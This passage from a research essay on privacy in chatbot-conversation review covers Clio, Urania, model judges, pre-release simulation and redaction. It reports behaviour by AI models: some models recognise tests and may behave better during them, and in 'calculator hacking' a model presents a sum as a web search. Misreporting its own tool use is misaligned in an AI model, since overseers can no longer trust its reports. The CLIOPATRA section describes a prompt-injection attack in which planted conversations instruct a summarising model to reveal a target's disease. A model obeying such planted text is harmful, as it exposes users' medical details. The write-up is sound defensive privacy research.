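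Like private synthetic data, Clio can't find rare patterns, even very serious ones, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. An analyst could learn that thousands of people ask about stopping antidepressants, but not that one of them is trying to stop before a custody hearing.

### Leaks from published summaries

Cluster summaries can reveal private details if the summarising model copies them from the conversations. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured this with 3,000 synthetic conversations, 60 per cent of which contained planted strings such as invented email addresses and phone numbers. When the software summarised each cluster by quoting examples from it, planted strings appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any.

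Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and used pattern-matching software to redact the summaries. None of the planted strings got through, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. This is weak evidence that the defence works, because the redaction software had patterns designed to match the planted strings. The high leak rate doesn't apply directly to Clio, because Clio paraphrases conversations instead of quoting them.

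*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested an attack on a copy of Clio that the researchers ran themselves. The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's, so that they land in the same cluster, and includes instructions in them that cause the summarising model to reveal the target's details. The researchers attacked 100 synthetic medical chats, mixing each with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of possible diseases.

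A language model that guessed the disease from those facts, without seeing Clio's output, was right 22 per cent of the time. The table shows how much the published summaries added to that accuracy. In the second column the attacker always answers, and in the third it answers only when a summary appears to reveal the disease.

| Models used to run Clio | Diseases identified | Targets for whom a cautious attacker gave an answer | Share of those answers that were right |
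|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 65 per cent comes from Qwen models, although Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude. With Claude, the cautious attacker got an answer for about one target in six. The attack also became harder as the dataset grew. An attacker who knew five symptoms got an answer for 26 per cent of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8 per cent among 10,000 and 2 per cent among 100,000. Clio's own studies often use a million conversations. But the two answers among 100,000 conversations were both right, so the system still failed to protect those two targets.

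Annamalai and colleagues gave Clio's auditor 163 cluster descriptions that had revealed a target's disease, and it flagged none. It gave more than half a perfect score, explaining that they contained no names and that the symptoms were generic. A more powerful Claude model did no better. The auditor made the same mistake as a redaction filter that leaves in the nurse's job and the size of her town. Its failure also weakens the evidence from Anthropic's test on 5,000 conversations, which relied on the same kind of auditor.

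#### Anthropic's privacy audit

The risk became more pressing when Anthropic let outsiders use the system. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation non-profit METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only cluster descriptions and counts, which Anthropic then published.

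According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from these results and failed. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size. Anthropic also considered attackers who plant conversations, but judged the method too difficult to be a serious risk. They would not know the study's sampling times or research questions, and their conversations would have to be selected at random, meet the minimum cluster size, and pass both automated and human review.

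Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or someone who knows one, could know the study's design in advance, and that the audit did not test attacks that use planted conversations. Both findings can be true, because the Imperial team tested what a reader can learn from finished summaries, while the attack requires someone to influence the summaries before they are written.

Random sampling probably protects the nurse better than Anthropic's other safeguards. If a study samples one conversation in a thousand, hers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being included, however many conversations an attacker plants. Someone who wanted her medical history for a custody case would almost always fail. Sampling would protect her much less if the company analysed every conversation about antidepressants.

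### Urania's formal guarantee

*URANIA*, by Google researchers (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), presents a similar system with a differential privacy guarantee, which puts a mathematical limit on such leaks. Peter Kairouz worked on both *URANIA* and *CLIOPATRA*, the attack on Clio.

Urania begins as Clio does, by summarising each conversation and turning the summary into an embedding. It then departs from Clio in four ways:

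1. A private clustering algorithm adds noise when it chooses the centre of each cluster. Each conversation goes to the nearest centre.
2. Software adds noise to the size of every cluster and drops those that fall below a threshold.
3. A language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each of a sample of conversations in the cluster. Software counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent.
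4. Another model writes the description from those keywords alone.

The nurse's message might contribute "antidepressant", "withdrawal" and "custody", but it could contribute "Dunmore Feed" only if that name were already on the list. The model that writes the description never receives her message.

The privacy budgets of the separate steps add up:

total ε = ε for the centres + ε for the sizes + ε for the keywords

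Building the keyword list from private conversations uses a little more of the privacy budget. Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public chat dataset and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's descriptions.

| Total epsilon, including the keyword list | Topics covered |
|---|---|
| No noise | 90.7% |
| 17 | 72.3% |
| 14 | 46.1% |
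| 8 | 27.1% |
| 5 | 7.8% |

Urania's privacy protections severely reduce the range of topics it captures. At an epsilon of 17, the formal guarantee allows an attacker's odds to change by a factor of about 24 million, yet Urania still loses more than a quarter of the topics. At an epsilon of 5, it loses nearly all of them, and the number of clusters falls from about 3,700 to 300. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the clustering algorithm, which places many centres far from any real conversations, so a better algorithm might reduce it.

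A language model also compared private and non-private descriptions of the same conversations. It rated the private ones better 62 to 70 per cent of the time, perhaps because descriptions built from a few common keywords are more focused. But when it scored them separately, both kinds averaged less than 1.4 out of 5. Such a comparison also can't show which subjects have disappeared from the results.

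Urania did weaken the CLIOPATRA attack. Annamalai and colleagues made the test difficult by using the list of possible diseases as the keyword list. Against Clio, all of the attacker's confident answers were right. Against Urania at an epsilon of 25, between 15 and 51 per cent were right, depending on the models, because the noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the description. At an epsilon of 50, the range was 58 to 100 per cent. Noise can therefore hinder a particular attack even when the formal guarantee is weak.

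The guarantee applies to each conversation rather than each user, and it covers only the published descriptions. Liu and colleagues note that it does not address the risks of collecting all the conversations in one place or giving them to an outside company's model.

### AI feedback and model judges

An AI system can also do the contractor's job of comparing replies. In AI feedback, developers give a model the user's message, two replies and a written principle, such as "choose the reply that is less likely to cause harm". They use the model's answer as the preference label. Anthropic popularised the method in 2022 as constitutional AI, in which a model judged harmlessness while people still judged helpfulness.

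The label can record how confident the model is. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.9 that Reply B, which warns the nurse not to rush, is better than Reply A with its ten-day plan. Engineers can train the reward model to predict 0.9 instead of a certain preference for B. In the usual formula, this means that B's score should exceed A's by

ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2

With AI feedback, the rest of RLHF can stay the same. No reviewer sees the nurse's message, but the reward model still trains on it, so AI feedback doesn't reduce memorisation.

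A model that scores replies for testing rather than training is usually called a model judge or grader. Both uses depend on how closely the model's judgements match those of careful people.

Tamkin and colleagues compared Claude's judgement with people's on one question, how concerning a conversation is. Staff and Claude each rated 200 real conversations from 1 to 5. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean identical order. But Anthropic's safety software had already flagged half of the conversations, and agreeing about a mixture of flagged and random chats is easier than agreeing about ordinary ones. Deciding whether a chat is dangerous is also a different task from deciding which of two decent replies is better.

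A high correlation can also hide a consistent bias. If Claude had rated every conversation one point too high, the correlation would be the same. The appendix to Anthropic's 2026 pilot warns of a bias in this direction. When researchers ask Claude to find a problem in every conversation, it finds one, however small, and may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice" or agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic adds that its published accuracy figures cover the topics of conversations, not judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' feelings. It advises researchers not to use the clusters to estimate how common a harm is.

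Such a bias could make training worse. A judge that treats any discussion of medicine as unqualified advice might mark down Reply B for explaining what happens when someone stops sertraline quickly. A chatbot trained on many labels like that could learn to tell people to see a doctor and say nothing else.

A badly worded question can also produce misleading descriptions. Anthropic suspected this had happened with one question in the Oxford study and removed all of its results. Anthropic acknowledges that these errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Researchers in the pilot first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations.

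AI judges do better on questions that have an independent answer. METR asked Claude to estimate how long programming tasks would have taken without AI, and found that some of the estimates correlated with times developers had recorded. There is no similar record of whether a reply to the nurse was kind or condescending.

#### Blind spots that models share

Adding a second model does not help if both models make the same mistake. In the CLIOPATRA tests, auditors from four model families all missed the leaks. The researchers had chosen those cases because they revealed a disease, so the result does not give a general error rate. But it shows that replacing one auditor with another may leave the same leaks undetected.

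Comparing two systems can still expose some errors. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers, which flag harmful conversations, with Claude's ratings of the same material. The two correlated at 0.71 across clusters. The disagreements showed that the classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications, questions about computer security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often missed requests to translate sexually explicit text. But staff who look only at disagreements will miss errors that both systems make.

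### Testing new models on old conversations

OpenAI now uses model judges to test a chatbot before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method. The company takes a recent conversation, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. A model judge then checks the new reply for faults. The company can use the results to estimate how often each fault will occur, then compare the estimate with the actual rate after release.

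In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They explain that the conversations came from users who allowed training, and that software first removed account details and identifying information. They excluded temporary chats, business customers' data and conversations with attached files. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading, in 20 categories such as self-harm, fabricated facts and lying about the use of tools. No category is specifically for unsafe medical advice, though the mental health category might cover Reply A.

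Real conversations matter here because models often recognise artificial tests and may behave better during them. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4 per cent of real ones and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99 to 100 per cent of the traditional tests. A model would probably recognise a test more often if it used synthetic users instead of the nurse's own words.

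The forecasts were useful but uneven, and were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5. The rate of a prohibited kind of content changed by at least that much between models in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, while tests built from deliberately difficult prompts did so in seven. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each fault would be as common as in the previous model. The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do sums but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the grader later found 35.2.

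#### Checking the grader

Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had already validated for its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Comparing their forecasts with later results does not test the graders further, because the same graders produced both figures. If a grader missed half of all fabricated facts both before and after release, the forecast would still look accurate.

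Even a small error rate is a problem when faults are rare. Suppose a fault occurs in 10 replies out of 100,000, and the grader catches every case but also wrongly flags one sound reply in 10,000. About half of its flags will be false. Staff could discover this by reading a few dozen flagged conversations, but to find faults the grader missed, they would have to read far more conversations that it did not flag. At the rate the grader found for calculator hacking, a person reading random replies would see about one case in every 2,800 replies.

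OpenAI reports only totals from the study. This protects users' privacy from readers of the paper, but an employee could still have opened a conversation to investigate a result.

Williams and colleagues also repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a source with fewer privacy problems because its users had agreed to share them. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, so a newer collection of donated conversations might do better. A company may be able to make a rough estimate of common faults from donated conversations alone.

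### Whether machine reading is a new flow of information

A company can argue that a machine's reading does not breach contextual integrity because no person learns anything. Claude has already processed the nurse's message to answer it, and having a similar model process it again reveals the information to nobody new. Email providers have run spam filters over private messages for decades, and most people don't feel that a stranger has read their mail. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* makes this argument, assuring users that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations.

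One objection is that AI systems make it practical to read far more conversations. By the rough calculation for Project Lily, 500 reviewers might read 18 million conversations in a year. At the prices Tamkin and colleagues give, Clio could process the same number for about $9,000. Most conversations used to stay private in practice, whatever the terms of service allowed, because having people read them took too much time and money, and machine reading removes that limit.

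A language model can also infer things about users that they never stated, whereas a spam filter just sorts messages. When the Oxford group studied how people felt while using Claude, the tool had to infer a state of mind from each conversation. In Nissenbaum's terms, this changes the type of information, even if analysts see only totals. Tamkin and colleagues concede that some users may find the system invasive, and that totals could reveal something sensitive about a whole community without identifying anyone in it.

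The objection about escalation is harder to answer because Anthropic also uses Clio for safety investigations. For these, it turns off the minimum cluster size and the final audit, and staff can link the results to individual accounts. A small number of authorised employees then read conversations that the company's systems have flagged. This is how they found people reselling access to Claude and networks of automated accounts producing spam. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company also shares intelligence from its investigations with authorities where appropriate. The help page's promise therefore holds for research into general patterns, but not for every use of Clio.

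In the safety version, an AI system selects whose conversation a person reads next. This is a new flow of information under Nissenbaum's test because it has a new recipient and a new condition for passing the information on. It may well be justified, as a doctor's duty to report certain diseases is, but the company has to explain why and tell users about it. The false alarms over job applications show that a person may read users' conversations even when those users have done nothing wrong.

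The research version is much less intrusive, as long as its summaries don't leak. The five parameters leave unclear whether software counts as a recipient, which is one reason to adopt the sixth parameter Datta proposed, which covers how information is used. It would distinguish a program that blocks spam from one that catalogues users' moods, even though no person reads the messages in either case. The EU's GDPR already avoids this question because it applies to automated processing as well as to reading by people.

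### Where people still have to read

People still need to read conversations when a mistake would have consequences for the user. Tamkin and colleagues write that Anthropic does not ban accounts solely because of a Clio cluster, since a harmless user's conversation may have landed in it. Checking first means a reviewer sees the user's conversation, but without that check, users would be penalized by software with no one confirming that it was right.

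Before sharing results with the three outside groups, Anthropic's staff also reviewed every AI-written description of an open-ended cluster and altered or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of them. Reviewing descriptions is far less intrusive than reading the conversations, but it catches only the problems visible in a description.

Graders also need new tests, because a new model can develop faults that no earlier test included. Donated conversations could supply some of the material. But the trouble with the pilot's questions suggests that a grader that performs well on WildChat may still misread ordinary users, and only a person who reads some of their conversations can find that out.

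## What reviewers miss when they see less

A reviewer who reads the nurse's whole message knows that she wants to stop sertraline, that she has two or three weeks, and why she is in a hurry. A reviewer who reads a redacted version may have to judge the reply without one of those facts. Judging a reply without knowing the user's circumstances is called context-blind rating, and judging it with that knowledge is called context-aware rating. Opt-outs and business contracts instead keep entire conversations from reviewers.

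### The same advice for different people

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much a safety rating changes when the judge learns who asked the question. They chose four themes in health, such as dieting and substance use, and four in personal finance, such as debt and buying a home. A language model drafted questions from Reddit posts, and two researchers kept six for each theme. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions, which contained no personal details.

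People with professional experience in health care or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, illness and isolation. The researchers selected three profiles for each level and theme. Each profile covered 14 facts, such as age, income, family situation and health.

OpenAI's o3 model judged the replies with and without the profiles. It estimated how likely and severe any harm would be and how well the reply guarded against it, then scored the reply from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The table gives the range of average scores across the three chatbots.

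| What the judge knew about the user | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.98–5.08 | 4.62–5.04 |
| Low-vulnerability profile | 5.12–5.36 | 5.36–5.76 |
| Medium-vulnerability profile | 4.01–4.54 | 4.36–4.90 |
| High-vulnerability profile | 2.82–3.03 | 2.86–3.22 |

For highly vulnerable users, the safety scores of the same replies fell from about 5 (safe) to about 3 (somewhat unsafe). One of these users, a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia, asked how to lose weight without gyms or expensive diet plans. The reply recommended eating a little less, weighing oneself once or twice a week and measuring one's waist, which is ordinary advice for many adults but could cause her to relapse. It suggested only at the very end that people with a history of disordered eating see a professional.

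Another example is less convincing. A single father who earns $18,000 a year from irregular work and owes $3,500 on credit cards receives a small inheritance. Kempermann and colleagues object that the chatbot told him to put the money in a savings account, though his debt cost him far more in interest than the savings would earn. But the chatbot suggested the account only while he decided what to do, and its next step included paying off expensive debt.

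The judge's instructions may also have produced part of the two-point drop, because they allowed it to subtract a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with strong resources. The drops ranged from 1.8 to 2.2 points, so if the judge had subtracted that point every time, 0.8 to 1.2 points would remain unexplained. The increases for low-vulnerability users were all smaller than one point, so the added point could explain them entirely.

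The clients were hypothetical, no person rated the replies, and the researchers did not check the judge's scores against those of doctors or financial advisers. They describe the study as exploratory and are more confident in the direction of the effect than in its size.

The study did not test redaction. Its chatbots had as little information about the clients as the context-blind judge did, whereas in human review the chatbot has usually received the full message and only the reviewer sees less. A reviewer could therefore also be too harsh. For example, one who can't see that the nurse mentioned a court hearing might mark down Reply B for telling her to ask her lawyer.

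### Facts that users supply themselves

Real users often describe their circumstances, so Kempermann and colleagues ran a second study in which they added one, three or five facts from the profile to the question. They chose the facts from two rankings. For each theme, ten professionals ranked the 14 facts by importance for safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models ranked them by how likely they would be to mention them. On average, the two lists shared 4.5 of their top five facts for health and 3.75 for finance. It made no significant difference which list the researchers used.

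The extra facts helped highly vulnerable users most, raising their context-aware scores from about 3 to almost 4. With five facts in the question, the average gap between the judge's scores with and without the full profile fell from a little over 2 points to between 1.3 and 1.4 for health advice, and from about 1.8 points to between 0.7 and 0.9 for financial advice.

These averages appear to count differences in both directions, so they would not reach zero even if the profile had no consistent effect. Low-vulnerability users still had gaps of 0.7 to 0.8 points with five facts. Compared with those users, five facts removed most of the extra gap for vulnerable users in finance, but in health the gap for vulnerable users was still almost twice as large.

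The judge without a profile could read any facts in the question, so its scores suggest that a reviewer who sees an unredacted message can still miss risks the user didn't mention. A summary of the user's earlier chats, like the one that can appear in Project Lily, might reveal some of those risks, but it would further reduce the user's privacy.

People may also disclose more or less in practice than they predict in a survey. In her first message, the nurse volunteers her medicine, her hearing and her reason for hurrying, but leaves out her dose and whether she has tried to stop before.

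### Raters who saw part of a dialogue

Experiments with human raters show that missing context can make replies look better than they are. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) used 40 dialogues in which one person recommended films to another. Paid raters judged whether a recommendation was relevant to the request and how useful the response was. Some saw only the current exchange, while others also saw some or all of the earlier dialogue. In later tests, raters saw the current exchange and a short substitute for the earlier dialogue.

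The table shows how well the raters agreed, measured by kappa. A kappa of 0 means they agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed.

| What raters saw besides the current exchange | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of the earlier dialogue | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All of the earlier dialogue | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first stated request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
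| A summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's statement of what the user wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Raters who saw less gave more positive ratings, probably because they had no grounds for objecting. If reviewers of medical advice behave the same way, hiding details would lead them to accept dangerous replies, which is a more serious error than rejecting safe ones.

Seeing the whole dialogue did not always help. Raters judging usefulness could also see the user's next message, which sometimes conflicted with what came earlier. For example, a user might mention a film, then say they planned to watch it when the recommender suggested it again. Raters who saw the whole dialogue disagreed about such cases.

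The missing context also changed the ratings. Usefulness ratings from people who saw only the current exchange matched those from people who saw the whole dialogue 14.6 per cent of the time. Random answers on a three-point scale would match about a third of the time, so losing the context probably shifted the ratings in one direction rather than only adding noise.

Raters agreed with each other most when they saw the user's first request, which simple software found by searching for phrases such as "looking for". A company might therefore be able to show reviewers less text and get more consistent ratings. But people in these dialogues usually stated one preference early and kept to it, whereas a chatbot user may not mention the important fact until much later. Raters also complained that GPT-4's summaries failed to convey the user's emotions, which could be a problem for companies that have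 a model rewrite messages before review.

High agreement does not prove the ratings were right. Siro and colleagues had no ratings from the people who asked for the films, so they could not determine how much context produced the most accurate judgements.

### When context changes little

Some judgements depend mostly on the words in front of the rater. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) compared two groups' ratings of 10,000 online comments for insults, hatred and other abuse. New raters could see the comment before each one, which earlier raters could not. After the researchers reduced each set of ratings to a yes or no, 94.7 per cent of the answers stayed the same.

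With context, the share of raters who found a comment toxic fell in 24.3 per cent of cases and rose in 9.6 per cent. "Keep the hell out", for instance, looks hostile until the reader learns that it answers a question about the title of a film. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because the two groups of raters were different people and the second was half the size of the first.

An earlier experiment, *Toxicity Detection* (2020), found that context affected the perceived toxicity of 13 out of 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, or 5.2 per cent. In that sample, raters who saw the context found more comments toxic overall. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) found that most corrections changed a label from toxic to non-toxic, and attributed them to the friendly or neutral tone of the surrounding conversation. The direction of the effect therefore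 varies with the material, but each of these experiments found that the effect is usually small.

A reviewer checking a chatbot's reply for emojis, insults or condescension may likewise need little beyond the reply and the last message. But a small average effect can hide large effects on individual comments. In the larger study, 70 per cent of raters found one comment toxic without context, and none did with it.

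Xenos and colleagues also trained a model to predict which comments depended on context. The 250 new comments they chose with it included clearly more context-dependent ones than 250 chosen at random. They suggest that moderators could use such a system to know when to look at the previous comment. A chatbot company could similarly give reviewers a short extract by default and reveal more only when a model predicts that seeing more would change the rating.

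### Outside readers and the users themselves

Even a reviewer who sees the whole conversation has to guess how the user experienced it. *Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) compared two sets of ratings for 1,920 dialogues between people and four chatbots designed to show empathy. The first set came from the people who took part, and the second from others who were later paid to read the dialogues. The correlation between the two sets was only 0.32, so the outsiders' ratings accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the participants' ratings. Ratings by GPT-4, given detailed instructions, had a correlation of 0.58 with the participants' ratings.

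Outsiders did better at comparing the chatbots overall. Their average scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the participants' scores, but the correlation between the two rankings was 0.61 and not statistically significant. The outsiders clearly distinguished only one chatbot from the rest, and that chatbot may explain much of the 0.97 correlation. Outside ratings may therefore be good enough to detect a large difference between two models but a poor guide to individual conversations.

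The researchers in that study gave each participant an emotion and a situation to act out. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022), 51 university students and staff instead asked for information they wanted, and trained people answered in place of a search system. Outside raters then read each dialogue and tried to judge the user's satisfaction on a five-point scale.

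The outsiders' initial agreement on whole dialogues was slightly worse than chance, with a kappa of −0.13. Reducing the scale to satisfied or not raised kappa to only 0.17. Many disagreements were small, since in more than 85 per cent of cases all three raters gave the same score or one differed from the other two by a single point. After the raters met to discuss their disagreements, kappa rose to a nearly perfect 0.96, but they could have agreed on an answer that the user would reject.

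Raters have similar trouble with direct comparisons. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two people read each of 175 pairs of dialogues and chose the dialogue they thought the user would find more satisfying, or called it a tie. They agreed 47.4 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.19. The people agreed with two AI judges more often, 59 per cent of the time on average, partly because the AI judges rarely called a tie.

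Users' own preferences are not a perfectly stable standard either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between the same pairs of replies again after three days, and preferred the same reply in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. They repeated 73.9 per cent of the choices they had first called "much better" and 58.6 per cent of those they had called "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the overall rate could plausibly be from 57 to 79 per cent. If people change their minds this often, some disagreement between users and reviewers is unavoidable, however much of the conversation reviewers can see.

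More background does not always make a judge more accurate. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) gave four AI judges the same material that users had, including research papers relevant to them, and asked which parts of a personalised research tool's output the users had liked. The judges did no better than always guessing that the user was satisfied. People who knew the users might have done better, but the experiment did not test that.

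Satisfaction ratings also miss some faults. In *GAUGE* (2026), a panel of three people rated customer service conversations, and an automatic check recorded whether the system had completed the task. The system had failed in 57.5 per cent of the conversations that the panel rated satisfactory. These failures were not obvious from the transcript alone.

The nurse might be delighted with Reply A because it praises her and gives her the plan she asked for. A reviewer who perfectly predicted her reaction would reward the flattery that Project Lily is supposed to reduce. To judge whether the reply is safe, the reviewer needs to know what would happen to the nurse if she followed the advice, and her medicine and deadline are better evidence of that than her satisfaction.

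### Ratings of redacted text

No published experiment seems to have asked people to rate the same chatbot conversations before and after redaction, or compared reward models trained on the two versions. Research on medical records had a similar gap years ago. *Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record*, a review of software that removes identifying details, found that none of the studies it covered had examined how removing those details affected readability or later attempts to extract information. The nearest evidence comes from tests of language models and studies of how people use redacted documents.

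Pal, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models*, masked names, places, dates and similar details in standard tests. They then repeated the tests where scores fell most, leaving visible the kind of detail each task required. The table shows some of the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Task | Original text | Fully masked | Needed details kept |
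|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a film review is positive | 95.8% | 95.5% | Not tested |
| Work out a date | 92.8% | 40.6% | 86.3% |
| Solve a school maths problem | 96.9% | 44.6% | 90.1% |
| Track objects that seven people swap | 100% | 4.8% | 93% |

The amount of masked text mattered less than whether the task depended on that text. In a test of judgements about causes, masking changed 91 per cent of the questions, but Claude's accuracy fell only from 69 to 63 per cent. Masking names and dates could therefore have little effect on reviewers' judgements of tone but make it much harder for them to check a schedule for stopping a medicine.

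When details were missing, Claude and GPT-4o tended to point this out, while the smaller Mistral model sometimes invented values and reasoned from them. A company that uses an AI judge on redacted conversations would need to check for such inventions, because the judge could give a confident score based on a fact it made up.

Replacing details with false ones can mislead a reader more than removing them. Ralevski, Taiyab and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Abstract Complex Social Determinants of Health*, had GPT-4 read 539 medical notes and identify those about pregnant women with unstable housing. It found 90.6 per cent of the current cases in the original notes but 81.2 per cent after software had disguised the identifying details, doubling the share it missed. When the dates were left unchanged, it still found only 83.4 per cent.

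Some of the errors came from the substitutes. The software had replaced towns with medical facilities and, in one note, with a jail, so GPT-4 sometimes concluded that a woman had nowhere stable to live. Shifted dates made past housing problems look current. GPT-4's flags were slightly more likely to be correct after the changes, which the researchers attribute to ordinary variation between runs.

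Dates can often be made less specific without hiding how much time passed. *A de-identified database of 11,979 verbal autopsy open-ended responses* describes how a team removed dates from interviews about people who had died. The team first replaced every date with a generic marker, then realised that this hid the time between symptoms. Recording the number of days took too much work, so the team numbered the years instead. That would be too coarse for the nurse, whose reviewer needs to know that she has only weeks.

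Masking names does much less damage. Meldau, Bista and colleagues (2024), in *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, tested software on 5,042 British reports of suspected side effects from medicines and vaccines. The software left 97 per cent of the reports untouched. An expert found it had removed clinically relevant information from about one report in 160, usually because it mistook another word for a name. It also missed 13 per cent of the words and initials in names, though the expert judged that only three reports still contained a name that could identify someone.

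#### Gaps that readers do not notice

A reviewer who knows that information is missing can refuse to guess, but reviewers may not notice the gap. In *Behavioral Health Professionals’ Perceptions on Patient-Controlled Granular Information Sharing (Part 2)*, researchers showed health professionals records with some information removed. In six of 32 coded responses, the professionals did not realise that anything was missing or were not sure. Some explained that they were used to working with incomplete records.

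Those professionals could ask a patient about a suspected gap, but a contractor cannot ask the nurse. The contractor can tell from a visible marker such as "[date]" that the nurse's message contained more, but not from a smoothly rewritten version. A company that rewrites messages this way should therefore tell reviewers which kinds of details it may have changed, and let them answer that they don't have enough information to choose.

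#### Details that bias the reader

Hiding information can also improve a judgement. Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021), in *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, studied 1,200 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. For each application, some reviewers read the original and others read a version without the applicant's name or institution. Among applications matched for quality and other features, the original versions from white scientists scored 0.20 standard deviations better than those from Black scientists. Redaction reduced the difference to 0.10.

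The planned statistical test did not show that redaction affected the two groups differently (p = 0.17), so the apparent improvement could be due to chance. Reviewers also correctly named the applicant or research group in about 21 per cent of reviews of redacted applications. Still, similar bias could arise in chatbot review. A contractor who disapproves of mothers taking antidepressants might judge the reply to the nurse differently from an identical reply to someone else.

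### What the nurse's reviewer needs

The nurse's message contains some details that a reviewer needs to judge the medical advice and others that only help to identify her. Several fall in between, because a less specific version would be just as useful to the reviewer.

| Detail in her message | What it contributes to the rating | Version that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Two years on sertraline | Determines which withdrawal advice is sound | Unchanged |
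| "How fast can I stop?" | Shows that she may stop suddenly | Unchanged |
| 14 May | Shows how little time she has | "In under three weeks" |
| Custody hearing | Explains the pressure and her fear about the treatment | Unchanged, or "a family court hearing" |
| Husband who will use it against her | Explains why she may hide her treatment | "My husband", without his name |
| School nurse | Suggests how much medical language she understands | "I work in health care" |
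| Neil Pruitt, Dunmore Feed, a town of 3,000 | Almost nothing | Remove |

The reviewer needs the question about speed even if the answer seems obvious. In the instructions for Kempermann and colleagues' judge, the example of advice that is virtually certain to cause harm is telling someone to stop prescribed medication immediately. Without the name or type of her medicine, a reviewer could not tell whether Reply A's ten-day plan was reckless or reasonable. The reviewer would also need the timing to judge whether Reply B was right to warn that withdrawal might coincide with her day in court.

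A filter like OpenAI's would probably hide the date but leave Dunmore Feed and the size of the town. Doing the reverse would improve both her privacy and the rating, though the reviewer would still learn that someone takes sertraline and faces a custody hearing.

The selection also has to change with the task. A reviewer checking the legal advice, for example, would need to know that the case concerns custody and which country's or state's law applies. The nurse never states the jurisdiction, so even her complete message would not be enough.

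### Conversations that never reach a reviewer

Better redaction cannot help with conversations that are missing from the review pool. If the nurse had opted out of training, or had used an account her school bought under a business contract, reviewers working on model improvement would normally never see her question. These exclusions would apply however common her case was, whereas synthetic data can lose it because it is rare.

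OpenAI's tests on past conversations exclude some data, including business accounts and temporary chats. They therefore probably under-represent work done under company contracts, such as drafting a client's legal documents. People may also choose temporary chats for the subjects that most embarrass them. Reviewers could then see too few long professional tasks and too few of the most sensitive requests, though we can't tell from the rules alone how large either effect is.

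The resulting bias depends on how many conversations are missing and how different they are:

rate in the pool − true rate = share excluded × (rate among included − rate among excluded)

Suppose users exclude 20 per cent of conversations from review, and dangerous questions about stopping a medicine make up 20 in every 100,000 excluded conversations but only 10 in every 100,000 of the rest. The true rate is 12 in every 100,000, but reviewers see 10, so the company underestimates the rate by a sixth. If users excluded 60 per cent, the true rate would be 16 and the company would underestimate it by more than a third. If such questions were less common in the excluded conversations than in the rest, the company would overestimate the rate instead.

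A company can count its opt-outs exactly, but it can't easily learn how those conversations differ without analysing text that users asked it not to use for training. It could give more weight to the remaining conversations from groups that opt out often, such as speakers of a particular language, but this works only if the members who allow training resemble those who don't. Someone who opts out because of a custody case may have little in common with others of the same age and nationality who never opened the settings.

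Feedback buttons also distort the pool of conversations available for review. On ChatGPT, giving feedback on a conversation overrides the user's opt-out. A smooth, confident answer that harms someone a week later would probably stay out of the pool, because the user had no reason to complain at the time.

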